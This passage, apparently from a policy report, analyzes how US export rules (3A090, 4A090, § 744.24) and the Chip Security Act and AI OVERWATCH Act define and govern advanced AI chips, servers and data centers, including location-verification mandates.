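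Foreign companies had asked for more information on invoices. Other commenters warned that heavy burdens on companies reexporting American goods could lead manufacturers to redesign their products without American parts. BIS presented the invoice rule as a way to reduce that burden. It also published a model certificate that suppliers and customers can send each other to explain why a foreign-made product may be subject to the EAR.

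Congress could use the same documents to tell integrators which products are subject to a governance duty. The certificate would be especially useful for a board made in Taiwan and installed in a server in Mexico, because that board may never appear in a US export filing.

### What Note 4 excludes

In eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, Note 4 to 3A090 provides that a chip Note 2 excludes from 3A090 also does not count when a company classifies a product under 4A090 or a .z paragraph. Note 4 also mentions exclusions under Note 3, but Note 3 only lists kinds of chips that 3A090 can cover, so the exclusion comes from Note 2.

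An integrator could build a server with eight RTX 4090D gaming cards, which have a combined TPP of about 37,700. If each card keeps its exclusion under Note 2, the server is not covered through those cards. Adding one H100 would bring the whole server into 4A090 or a .z paragraph, because Note 4 excludes particular chips rather than the machine that holds them.

A governance mandate should keep this rule to exempt ordinary gaming computers, but it would then have the same weakness as Note 2 for servers full of fast gaming cards.

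### An H100 on its way to a data center

The table shows an H100's path from the packaging plant to a rack. The companies and classifications are typical, but NVIDIA and its customers can divide the work in other ways.

| Product | Combined TPP | Likely classification | Who classifies it | Who ships it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaged chip | 15,832 | 3A090.a | NVIDIA | The foundry or packaging company |
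| Accelerator board with one chip | 15,832 | 4A090 or a .z paragraph | NVIDIA | A contract manufacturer working for NVIDIA |
| Server with eight chips | 126,656 | 4A090 or a .z paragraph | Dell, Supermicro or another integrator | The integrator or a reseller |
| Rack with four servers | 506,624 | Usually the same as the server | The integrator that assembles the rack | The integrator, or a cloud company moving its own equipment |

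NVIDIA supplies the chip's performance figures, and everyone later in the supply chain relies on them. Dell has no practical way or reason to measure the die area of an H100. It contributes knowledge of the server, including its encryption and 64-bit performance, which help determine the export-control entry that applies. If the chip vendor's figures are wrong, the board, server and rack can all be misclassified.

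The company that ships a product must also check the destination and the buyer, even if another company classified it. NVIDIA may sell a board to an integrator in Taiwan without knowing which data center will receive the finished server. The integrator normally knows at least the delivery address. A reseller may know more, or the server may be impossible to trace beyond the reseller.

Companies that don't design AI accelerators therefore become responsible for 3A090 chips. They include Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, which build servers for better-known brands and for cloud companies. If a mandate covered every item in 4A090 and the .z paragraphs without saying who must act, NVIDIA, the board manufacturer, the server maker and the company that fills the rack could each have duties for the same H100.

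Congress could avoid this duplication by treating a server as compliant if every covered chip in it has a working location feature. The chip vendor would then do most of the engineering, and the integrator would only have to avoid disabling the feature.

### The charges against three people tied to Supermicro

In March 2026, the US Justice Department announced charges against three people tied to the American server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder. Prosecutors alleged that the three had conspired to send servers containing controlled NVIDIA chips to China without licenses. Prosecutors put the sales involved at about $2.5 billion in 2024 and 2025. Supermicro was not a defendant.

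The case helps explain why lawmakers look beyond chip designers. The alleged diversion involved finished servers that NVIDIA neither assembled nor sold to the final buyer. If NVIDIA alone had to keep customer records, those records could end at the server maker.

However, the charges do not by themselves support a second hardware requirement for servers, because a location feature in each NVIDIA chip would stay with the chip no matter who installed or resold it. The allegations are a stronger argument against relying only on a server maker's own reports. The people accused include insiders, and if prosecutors are right, the company's ordinary sales records would have been a poor safeguard.

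### Which duty an integrator could carry

The least demanding option would be for an integrator to keep the chip's security feature enabled. The server's firmware, including the integrator's later updates, would have to let the chip receive timed messages and send signed replies. Before shipping, the integrator could send one test message to each chip and record the chip's identity next to the server's serial number. Integrators already test servers before delivery, so this should cost much less than designing a new security circuit.

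After the sale, Dell cannot stop a data center's owner from changing the firmware or disconnecting the server from the network. It would make more sense to hold Dell responsible for the condition in which it ships a server and for the updates it provides, and to hold the owner responsible for keeping the feature running.

An integrator could also report where its servers are. It knows the delivery address and may learn about a move when a customer asks for repairs. But a resold server may never return for service, and an address on an order does not prove that the equipment arrived there. Reports would be most useful when compared with the chip's own replies. If the two indicate different countries, BIS would have a specific shipment to investigate.

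The most demanding option applies when the chip has no location feature. Most servers contain a management controller, a small computer that lets an operator restart or repair the machine remotely. An integrator could store a secret key in a secure chip connected to this controller and have the server answer timed messages itself. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 1 millisecond means the server is at most about 100 kilometers away. Any delay the controller adds enlarges the area where the server could be.

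Location reporting by the server would work best against someone who diverts the entire server, but badly against someone who takes only the accelerators, because the server left behind could keep reporting an approved address. The server's management controller could check that the original accelerators are still installed, but a reliable check requires each accelerator to have an identity that is hard to copy. A chip with such an identity already has much of what it would need for its own location feature.

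A server-level feature could still help small accelerator vendors. Instead of each designing its own controller, several startups could sell chips in servers that share one design from a large integrator, which would spread the cost over many more machines. But a startup that sells bare accelerator cards would still depend on its customers to choose a compliant server.

For new chips, it makes sense to require vendors to build the feature and integrators to keep it enabled. A server-level feature is better suited to chips already on the market, which may otherwise have no location check.

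### How section 744.24 counts a data center

None of these duties would show who uses a chip remotely. An H100 in a Malaysian data center can pass every location check while a company in Beijing trains a model on it. In November 2026, BIS responded to that possibility with a new section of the EAR, § 744.24, on the computing power a data center supplies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long treated remote access differently from shipping hardware. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and confirmed this in 2014. In 2023, BIS restricted chips going to data centers abroad owned by companies headquartered in China, partly to stop those companies from training AI models there. A Chinese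 company could still rent the same chips from a Malaysian or American cloud provider. The May 2026 guidance on Chinese companies abroad did not change this. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that the guidance did not require data centers to stop using chips or end the servicing of their servers.

Under § 744.24, an exporter needs a license for 3A090 processors, or for 4A090 and .z products, if it knows they will go into a data center that supplies more than 12 million aggregate TPP to certain companies. These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. BIS adds up the TPP ratings of the chips supplied to these customers, so a site with 50,000 H100s can stay below the threshold if it supplies them with no more than 757.

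Several other provisions make the control harder to avoid:

- **Linked sites:** Morrison Foerster explains that data centers count together if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator cannot stay below the threshold merely by dividing one system between two buildings.
- **Later changes:** A data center may need a license if it begins supplying that much computing power after the chips arrive. The Bureau of Industry and Security puts this duty on the owner, the operator or another party making the transfer.
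- **Existing services:** A data center that was already above the threshold must get a license within 90 days of November 19, 2026, which is by February 17, 2027, or face future export restrictions.
- **Foreign-made servers:** The usual exemption for products with a small share of American content does not apply when a company knows of the prohibited use.

BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop or posts for a social media feed, because it judged that they do not pose the same security threat. An operator may therefore need to know what its customer is using the chips for, as well as where the customer's parent company is based.

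The rule also affects vendors that operate no data centers, because they have to ask their buyers about the buyers' own customers. Morales (2026) reported in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* that NVIDIA had told customers the rule could expose them to lawsuits for serving Chinese clients. NVIDIA knows how many chips it sells to a cloud company but cannot normally see who rents them a year later.

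### How many chips make 12 million TPP

To find how many chips exceed the threshold, divide 12 million by the TPP of one chip and take the next whole number.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million | Eight-chip servers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 575 | 72 |
| NVIDIA B300 | about 56,000 | 215 | 27 |

NVIDIA also sells the B300's design in large racks that each link 72 GPUs. Three such racks contain 216 and just exceed the threshold.

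Newer chips can reach the threshold in even less space. NVIDIA lists its Rubin GPU, presented in January 2026, at 35 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second for training and 50 quadrillion for inference. The training rate gives each chip a TPP of 140,000, so a rack of 72 would total about 10.1 million, below the threshold. The inference rate gives 200,000, which would put the same rack above it at 14.4 million. Whether BIS counts the higher rate would depend on how the chip reaches it, because TPP excludes speed gained by skipping zeros.

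The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3 had a combined TPP of roughly 25 to 32 million, depending on the version of the chip. The new threshold is between a third and a half of that. It is also less than half the annual limit in a licensing exception from the AI Diffusion Rule. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, another Wiley alert, gives that limit as 26.9 million TPP of advanced chips per buyer. The limits work differently, since the older one counted chips shipped in a year and the new one counts capacity supplied to particular companies.

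Like the thresholds in 3A090, a fixed threshold of 12 million TPP will apply to smaller fleets as chips get faster. A cloud company that replaces 700 H100s with 700 B300s for the same Chinese customer would increase that fleet's total from about 11.1 million TPP to 39 million.

### Whether exempt chips count

A data center with only exempt chips, such as RTX 4090Ds, can supply more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company without triggering this control, though other restrictions might apply.

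It is less clear whether exempt chips count toward the total at a data center that also has covered ones. BIS's explanation supports both readings. It refers in one place to "a significant volume of computing power", which could include every chip at the site, and in another to limiting access to significant volumes of advanced semiconductors, which suggests counting only covered chips. The earlier AI Diffusion Rule also favors counting only covered chips. It limited how much of their computing power trusted companies could place in other countries, and the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, a site for customs brokers, counted only chips that met or exceeded the scope of 3A090.a.

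The difference could decide whether an operator needs a license. Suppose a cloud company supplies a Chinese customer with 700 H100s and 500 H20s. The H100s have a combined TPP of about 11.1 million. If the H20s count, the total is about 12.3 million, and the next shipment of H100s for that service would need a license. If they don't count, the company could add 57 more H100s without a license.

Counting every processor would overstate AI capacity. A server's general-purpose processor may have a TPP of a few hundred, so 20,000 of them at 300 each would add 6 million TPP but little useful AI capacity. BIS could instead count only data center accelerators above a modest TPP floor. The comment period on the November rule gives BIS a chance to settle the question.

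### What a fleet threshold does to chip design

A threshold for a whole fleet removes one reason to make smaller chips. If NVIDIA divided an H100 into four equal parts, each would still be a 3A090.a chip. A data center would need four times as many of them to reach the 12 million threshold, but it would have the same computing power at that point, so neither NVIDIA nor its customer would gain anything under § 744.24.

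The result changes if the smaller chip falls outside 3A090, as a tenth of an H100 would. A data center could install 7,600 such chips, enough to exceed 12 million TPP, without needing a license under § 744.24. Before November 2026, exempt chips were attractive mainly because vendors could ship them more easily. Now cloud companies also have a reason to prefer them, because they can rent exempt chips to Chinese customers without tracking the fleet's total TPP, as long as no covered chips serve those customers.

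The rule therefore increases the advantage of chips just below the 3A090 thresholds, even though it measures computing power across a whole data center. The cost of extra packages, memory and links still limits that advantage, so a fleet of exempt chips would be most practical for inference on small models.

BIS could weaken this incentive by extending § 744.24 to cover data center accelerators that are otherwise exempt, once a fleet exceeds 12 million TPP. An operator would then need a license to add such chips for a Chinese customer, but a company buying 20 of them for its own office would not. This would tie the control more closely to the amount of computing power without making every small accelerator a 3A090 chip. The same approach would be hard to use in a governance mandate, because the vendor builds the chip before anyone knows the size of the fleet it will join.

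## Coverage definitions in the Chip Security Act and rival bills

Two bills in Congress would write a definition of advanced AI chips into law. The Chip Security Act is a governance mandate that would require some way of checking whether anyone has diverted an AI chip after it leaves the United States. The AI OVERWATCH Act is a licensing bill that would restrict sales to China and a few other countries without requiring a security feature on any chip. In December 2026 congressional leaders were preparing to attach both to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. Both definitions start from 3A090, but they differ on whether they cover some of the most important products, including the H20.

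### The Chip Security Act's list of entries

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, identifies products only by their export classification. It covers chips under 3A090 and 3A001.z, computers and other products under 4A090 and 4A003.z, and products in any entry that is a "successor or substantially similar" to those four. Representative Bill Huizenga's companion bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act*, has the same definition. Neither bill exempts gaming cards, so an exported RTX 5090 would need location verification because its TPP puts it in 3A090.a.

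Huizenga's office and the committee staff then faced industry complaints about scope, cost and timing. A July 2025 draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), kept the four entries but let the Secretary of Commerce limit the definition to products "marketed for artificial intelligence datacenter use". It also exempted companies that manufacture chips without designing them, so TSMC would not bear the duty for an NVIDIA chip it manufactures.

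The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), which estimates that version's cost, describes the covered products simply as advanced AI chips.

In June 2026 Huizenga filed the bill as an amendment to the House defense bill. The list in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) differs noticeably from those in the 2025 texts.

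| Text | Entries named | Wider wording | Products outside data centers | Deadline for the mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, both chambers | 3A090, 3A001.z, 4A090, 4A003.z | Successor or substantially similar *entries* | Covered | 180 days |
| July 2025 draft | The same four | The same | Commerce may exclude them | One year |
| June 2026 amendment | 3A090, 4A090, 5A002.z and "related .z" entries | Functionally equivalent or substantially similar *items* | Excluded | One year |

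The June amendment also excludes central processing units (CPUs) and network switch chips that mainly route traffic. The exclusions apply to a "covered integrated circuit", but the mandate applies to a "covered integrated circuit product". Commerce would probably treat the two terms as the same, though the drafters could easily fix the mismatch.

The change from similar *entries* to similar *items* is more important. Under the 2025 wording, Commerce would compare control numbers, so a product that no similar entry covered would stay outside the mandate. The June wording would have Commerce compare the products themselves. The H20 is not a 3A090 chip, but it uses the H100's die and has faster memory, so Commerce could reasonably call it substantially similar to an H100. NVIDIA could reply that this reading makes the 3A090 thresholds pointless, because any chip designed to fall just below them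 resembles a chip above them. The amendment does not settle the question, and a vendor that wrongly treats its chip as exempt would violate the Export Control Reform Act, the main export control statute.

None of the three texts excludes 3A090.c, the paragraph for high-bandwidth memory. Memory makers design their own chips, so the exemption for foundries would not help them. They sell high-bandwidth memory mainly for data center products. The June amendment refers to "a certain integrated circuit" in the listed entries, which might let Commerce exclude memory.

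### Servers with encryption

The May 2025 bill does not name 5A002.z or 5A992.z, the paragraphs for encryption products that contain 3A090 chips. If the "substantially similar" clause does not cover those entries, a server with eight H100s would need location verification when classified under 4A090, but not if its maker added encrypted storage and classified it under 5A002.z.

There is a fair argument for covering both servers. BIS created all the .z paragraphs for the same purpose, so 5A002.z is similar to 4A003.z in the relevant respect. But the sponsors named only two of the nine .z paragraphs, and a company could argue that they left out the other seven on purpose. That argument is stronger for 5A992.z, because the rest of that entry deals with ordinary mass-market encryption products.

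The gap is smaller than it looks for chips made in Taiwan, because the bill applies whenever someone exports a covered product or transfers it within a foreign country. A packaged H100 normally leaves its packaging plant as a 3A090.a chip, so it would need the feature before it went into a server. A chip packaged in the United States and exported inside a finished server might never be exported or transferred abroad on its own first. The gap would also be wider if a vendor classified the accelerator itself under an encryption entry.

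The server's classification could matter even when the chip has the feature, because the server maker controls firmware that the chip may need to answer location checks. If the server is outside the definition, its maker has no clear duty under the bill to keep the feature working.

The June 2026 amendment mostly closes this gap. It names 5A002.z and "related .z" entries, which should include 5A992.z, although the drafters could have removed any doubt by referring to all nine .z entries.

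### What the mandate requires

The June amendment would give Commerce one year from enactment to issue a final rule requiring a "chip security mechanism" for every covered product that a company exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted the product to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or to another destination that Commerce names. It could be an audit at the buyer's site, a periodic attestation by a trusted company, a timed message from a server at a known location, or another method that Commerce accepts. Before issuing the final rule, Commerce would have to report to Congress within 210 days of enactment and propose regulations within 270 days. If the law were enacted in late December 2026, the mechanisms would be required by late December 2027. Commerce would assess possible improvements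 within two years of enactment and could require them up to two years after completing that assessment.

The duty has become less strict as the list of products has grown. The May 2025 bill specifically required location verification. The committee version quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) would accept other mechanisms but require verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June amendment requires it only to the extent consistent with Commerce's recommendations. The committee version would also require companies to report when a mechanism failed to confirm a chip's status, while the June amendment lets Commerce decide whether to include that requirement.

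The amendment does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to hardware. Redesigning a chip is the most expensive way to comply, so if Commerce accepts audits or a software update, covering a startup's chip by mistake would cost much less than seemed likely under the 2025 bill.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act's definition

Republican Senator Jim Banks introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* in May 2026 with Democrat Elizabeth Warren and four other senators, including Cotton. A product is covered if it meets any of these tests:

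- **Classification:** It falls under 3A090, 4A090 or a related entry.
- **Similarity:** It is functionally equivalent or substantially similar to such a product. The bill mentions certain 5A002.z products as examples.
- **Arithmetic:** It is a processor with a TPP of 4,800 or more, a TPP of 2,400 or more and a performance density of 1.6 or more, or a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 3.2 or more.
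- **Bandwidth:** It is a processor that reaches at least 1,400 gigabytes per second in DRAM bandwidth, at least 1,100 in interconnect bandwidth, or at least 1,700 when the two are added together.

The arithmetic test has the same outer boundary as 3A090.a and 3A090.b combined. The bandwidth figures match those in Intel's 2025 letter to its Chinese customers, so they would cover the H20.

A product that contains a covered chip is also covered, however the product itself is classified. A server with H100s would therefore be covered even if its encryption features changed its classification.

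The bill excludes CPUs and anything that is not designed or marketed for data centers. Unlike Note 2 to 3A090, the data center exclusion has no TPP ceiling, so it exempts both the RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000 Workstation Edition. The existing BIS controls on those cards would remain. The CPU exclusion is more useful here than in the Chip Security Act, because a modern server CPU can exceed the bandwidth limits. For example, AMD gives a memory bandwidth of 1,600 gigabytes per second for its Venice server CPUs. AMD's MI300A, which combines CPU and GPU cores in one package, would probably remain covered, because the CPU exclusion does not apply to GPUs "or similar products".

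The bandwidth test has no TPP floor, so it could also cover processors with little value for AI. NEC's Vector Engine 3.0, a Japanese processor for scientific computing, reads about 2,450 gigabytes per second from memory but has a TPP of only about 314. Commerce would have to decide whether the Vector Engine counts as a CPU. Broadcom's Tomahawk 5 network switch can move 6,400 gigabytes per second, and whether the test covers it depends on whether it has a "digital processing unit". The June version of the Chip Security Act excludes switches.

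The bill does not define DRAM bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, and 3A090 does not define them for processors. A link that carries 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) each way has a bandwidth of 600 GB/s if Commerce counts one direction and 1,200 GB/s, which is above the limit, if it counts both.

### Covered and restricted chips

The Act would require a license to send a covered chip to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those countries. The State Department could add other countries that are under a US arms embargo. At least 30 days before approving a license, Commerce would have to send Congress the application and certify, among other things, that the sale would not help the country's military or reduce the supply of chips to American buyers.

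Some covered chips are also "restricted", and Commerce would have to deny every license for them. A data center chip is restricted if it has a TPP of at least 21,000, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 21. The H200 falls just outside these limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a density of 19.4. The density limit prevents NVIDIA from avoiding the ban by splitting a newer chip into smaller ones. A quarter of a B300 would have a TPP of about 14,000, but its density would still be about 35 if the full chip has roughly 1,600 square millimeters of logic.

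Any chip that meets the ordinary arithmetic test is also restricted if its vendor first marketed it after January 1, 2026. As a result, Commerce could license the H200 for sale to China but would have to refuse a startup's 2026 chip with a TPP of 1,700 and a density of 3.3, even though the H200 has more than nine times the TPP.

Because the bandwidth test does not determine which chips are restricted, a new chip like the H20, with modest processing power and very fast memory, could still qualify for a license.

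The license requirement appears to end the use of Notified Advanced Computing for data center chips going to China, and the Act would bar Commerce from issuing a general license instead. Commerce would also have to deny applications for all covered chips until two weeks after it sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. The May text sets no deadline for that strategy.

### Which parts of the definition can change

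The AI OVERWATCH Act freezes the formulas for TPP and performance density as they stood in 3A090 on January 1, 2026. BIS could later revise the formulas for its own controls, but changing how it calculates TPP would not exempt a chip from the Act. The freeze also preserves the formulas' ambiguities, such as how to count the Taalas HC1's multiplications by a constant. BIS could explain how it interprets the frozen formulas, but only Congress could amend them for the Act.

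The head of BIS could revise the numerical limits or add new measures without a new law, starting 24 months after Commerce submits the AI strategy. The change must not harm national security, and Commerce must consult two congressional committees and update the strategy at least 30 days before the change takes effect. The Operating Committee for Export Policy, a group of agencies that reviews license applications, must also approve the change by majority vote.

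If Commerce submitted the strategy in June 2027, the limits could not change before June 2029. By then, NVIDIA's data center GPUs would be about five times as fast as they were at the start of 2026, if their 16-bit performance kept doubling every 1.43 years, the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found.

BIS could still widen the definition immediately by lowering the threshold in 3A090, because the Act covers products "classified under" 3A090 without fixing that entry's text as of a particular date. Raising the threshold would not remove chips that still met the limits in the statute. BIS could remove those only through the slower procedure.

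The Chip Security Act sets no numerical thresholds of its own, so its coverage would change with 3A090. If BIS raised the TPP threshold from 4,800 to 10,000 and removed the lower tiers, the mandate would no longer cover chips below 10,000 unless Commerce found them similar to the chips that remained. The June amendment directs Commerce to modify the definition "routinely", but only to keep it limited to data center products. Relying on 3A090 makes the mandate easy to update, but it also lets a decision about export licenses determine which chips need a security feature.

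### Six products under each definition

The table applies the definitions to products whose TPP was calculated in earlier sections. It assumes that AMD sells the Versal chip for data centers.

| Product | Relevant figures | Chip Security Act, May 2025 | Chip Security Act, June 2026 | AI OVERWATCH Act, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H20 | TPP 2,368; memory 4,000 gigabytes per second | No | Unclear; depends on similarity | Yes, through bandwidth |
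| NVIDIA H200 | TPP about 15,800; density 19.4 | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not restricted |
| NVIDIA RTX 5090 gaming card | TPP 6,704 | Yes | No | No |
| FuriosaAI RNGD inference ASIC | TPP 4,096; density 6.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not restricted |
| AMD Versal VC2802 FPGA | TPP about 3,240 | Yes, probably through 3A001.z | Yes, through a related .z entry | Yes, but not restricted |
| AMD EPYC 9684X server CPU | TPP in the hundreds | No | No | No |

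The bills' most important disagreement is over NVIDIA's H20. The government restricted its sale to China in April 2025 because of its bandwidth, but the Chip Security Act, introduced a month later, would have let NVIDIA ship it without location verification. Only the AI OVERWATCH Act clearly covers it. Adding the same bandwidth test to the Chip Security Act would make that bill cover the H20 too.

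The bandwidth test would not cover NVIDIA's RTX6000D, whose reported memory bandwidth is just below the limit. Commerce would have to rely on the arithmetic test or the similarity clause to cover that chip.

The Chip Security Act covered the RTX 5090 at first but later exempted it. The exemption spares gamers and their suppliers, but neither bill has a rule for a buyer who installs thousands of the cards in a data center.

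### Which vendors each bill binds

The Chip Security Act would reach many more vendors than the AI OVERWATCH Act, because it applies to exports to every foreign country. It would impose duties on NVIDIA, AMD and Intel for their data center accelerators, and on smaller companies such as Groq and FuriosaAI. The mandate would cover foreign vendors' chips that are subject to the EAR.

The mandate would also bind companies that do not normally sell chips. Google's Ironwood TPU, for example, performs about 4,600 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 36,900. When Google sends these chips to its own data center in another country, it exports a covered product. The same would apply to Amazon's and Microsoft's most powerful chips.

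These large companies would probably find compliance easiest. The June amendment accepts attestations from American-headquartered companies that keep secure control of their chips, so Google could account for the TPUs in its own buildings. FuriosaAI's Korean customers could use that method only if Commerce determined they were reliable. Otherwise FuriosaAI would need audits or a software check, which cost more per chip for a vendor with few sales spread across many sites.

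The amendment does not specify who must provide the mechanism, but it requires Commerce to seek public comments on which categories of people have duties. The Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to place the requirement on exporters, while FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), an advocacy group's endorsement, describes it as a duty on chip manufacturers. If exporters are responsible, a server maker such as Dell would have to show that each H100 server it ships has a working mechanism. Most of that burden would move to NVIDIA if the duty falls on chip manufacturers.

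A vendor could also lose sales to a foreign rival outside the mandate. The June amendment therefore requires Commerce to assess foreign competition every year and lets it waive the requirements if it finds that they burden American competitiveness too much, conflict with national security interests, and leave a problem with foreign chips that its other export powers have not solved. Congress would get 30 days' notice, up from seven in the July 2025 draft.

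The AI OVERWATCH Act would mainly bind companies that want to sell data center chips to China. NVIDIA and AMD have the most sales at stake. The license requirement would barely affect Google, which never sends its TPUs there, and a startup selling only in Europe would have no new duty. The Act could even benefit American cloud companies, because it would exempt "trusted" American companies from certain license requirements when they keep control of chips outside embargoed countries. One condition is that they keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

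### Arguments about the mandate

Supporters of the Chip Security Act argue that current enforcement is weak. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS as so short of resources that it has been almost impossible to crack down on smuggling. Automatic checks would let BIS direct its few investigators to chips that don't respond or that respond from the wrong place. The 2025 bill also presents the mandate as a way to relax controls on friendly countries, since the United States could approve larger shipments with better evidence of where the chips went.

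The Congressional Budget Office estimated that BIS would need the equivalent of ten full-time employees, costing $12 million through 2031. It also found that a duty to supply information would cost companies without licenses less than $214 million a year, the threshold for a significant private-sector mandate. Because the office did not count export license conditions as mandates, its estimate is a poor guide to what vendors would spend on the mechanisms, especially for sales to countries that need no license.

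The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In a reply to trade associations, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, pointed to working prototypes on H100s and to NVIDIA's statement that software-based location verification is technically feasible to develop. It also objected to the associations' demand for global-scale testing before any mandate, arguing that companies cannot test at that scale without deploying the technology.

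Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor of the bill, added to this dispute in November 2026. He told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA representatives had privately said the company could implement the measures, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster summarized their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

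Foster has a stake in the bill, and only he has described the private conversation, so his account is weak evidence by itself. But it fits the earlier statement quoted by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and NVIDIA announced a tool in December 2025 that lets customers monitor chips across data center locations. NVIDIA can probably build at least a basic software check.

That does not prove that every covered vendor can do the same. NVIDIA has a large software team and regular contact with the companies that run its chips. The association also represents companies with fewer engineers and different hardware, such as FPGA makers. These differences are a stronger argument for choosing the covered products carefully and offering several ways to comply than for having no mandate.

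Some critics think the bill asks for too little. Rehman, a blogger who supports stricter controls, objected that a buyer who could predict an inspection could hide that chips were missing. Random visits would be harder to prepare for. Rehman also thought a year was too long to wait, given how fast AI is developing. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he planned a stricter bill for 2027. It would require advanced GPUs to have a license to operate, and the license would be checked before the chip could connect.

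### Arguments about the licensing bill

Senator Jim Banks presented the AI OVERWATCH Act as reinforcing the administration's policy by writing President Trump's restrictions on the most advanced chips into law (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The bill's TPP ceiling of 21,000 supports that description, because BIS used the same figure in January 2026. But the bill would also make sales below the ceiling much harder by ending existing licenses and temporarily blocking new ones.

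FDD Action (2026) and other organizations asked Congress to review chip exports much as it reviews foreign military sales. Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, traced the dispute partly to a struggle between Congress and the president over who controls export policy, noting that the White House's AI czar criticized the bill while much of the national security establishment praised it. That struggle helps explain the frozen formulas, which make it harder for a future administration to change the definition to approve more sales but also slow legitimate corrections.

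Opponents focused on lost sales and on the use of the defense bill to pass chip controls. Mills reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026) that Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the provisions. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt called for a defense bill without them, arguing that Congress should protect technology without harming the AI chip industry. China's government also objected, and Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) that it called the measures a threat to supply chains.

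The objection about lost sales is strongest for chips that Chinese buyers can easily replace with domestic ones. It is weaker for the B300, because Chinese vendors have no chip as fast. The Act does not directly distinguish the two cases. Its rule for chips marketed after January 1, 2026, would ban slow new accelerators along with fast ones, so American vendors could lose sales even where the security benefit is small.

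### The defense bill in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank. On June 28 the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, filed a version of the Act as another *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, alongside Huizenga's. In July Senator Jim Banks' office shared a news report (*Tech*, 2026) that the Senate manager's amendment, a package of changes to the defense bill, would contain the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which deals with chipmaking equipment.

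Cooper and Burke (2026) write in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their own versions of the defense bill. Negotiators then had to agree on one text, and on December 3 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding all three chip bills to it. Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China in Must-Pass* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and cites Bloomberg as reporting that the package could appear within days.

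As of December 4, Congress had neither released nor enacted the final text. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than 50 years, so the provisions have a good chance of becoming law if they stay in the bill.

The negotiators may have changed the chip definitions, however. Faisal reported that the AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of chips as advanced as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, for at least 18 months. In the May text, the ban on restricted chips has no end date. If negotiators rewrote the length of the ban, they may also have rewritten the chip definition. The points to check in the Chip Security Act are whether the final list keeps the related .z entries and whether it covers the H20 by bandwidth or leaves that decision to Commerce.

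## Using export definitions for obligations inside the United States

The Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act apply when someone exports a product or moves it between or within foreign countries. If NVIDIA sells an H100 to a data center in Ohio and the chip stays there, neither bill requires anything of NVIDIA for that chip. Congress could extend location verification to such chips, and 3A090 would be the obvious definition to borrow. But Congress would first have to create authority over domestic sales, because BIS has almost none.

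### Where export authority ends

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues its chip rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). In its February 2025 correction to 3A090, BIS describes this authority as covering exports, reexports and "transfers (in-country)" of items under American jurisdiction. A reexport goes from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within a single *foreign* country, so the term does not cover a sale from Nevada to Texas.

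The chip in Nevada is still subject to the EAR. BIS can therefore control its export, but not who uses it in Texas or which circuits it must contain. BIS's authority extends beyond exports in limited cases. A seller who knows that the buyer is about to export the chip illegally can violate the regulations by selling it, and ECRA lets BIS restrict Americans' support for certain foreign weapons programs and intelligence services. Neither power would authorize a general requirement for domestic chips.

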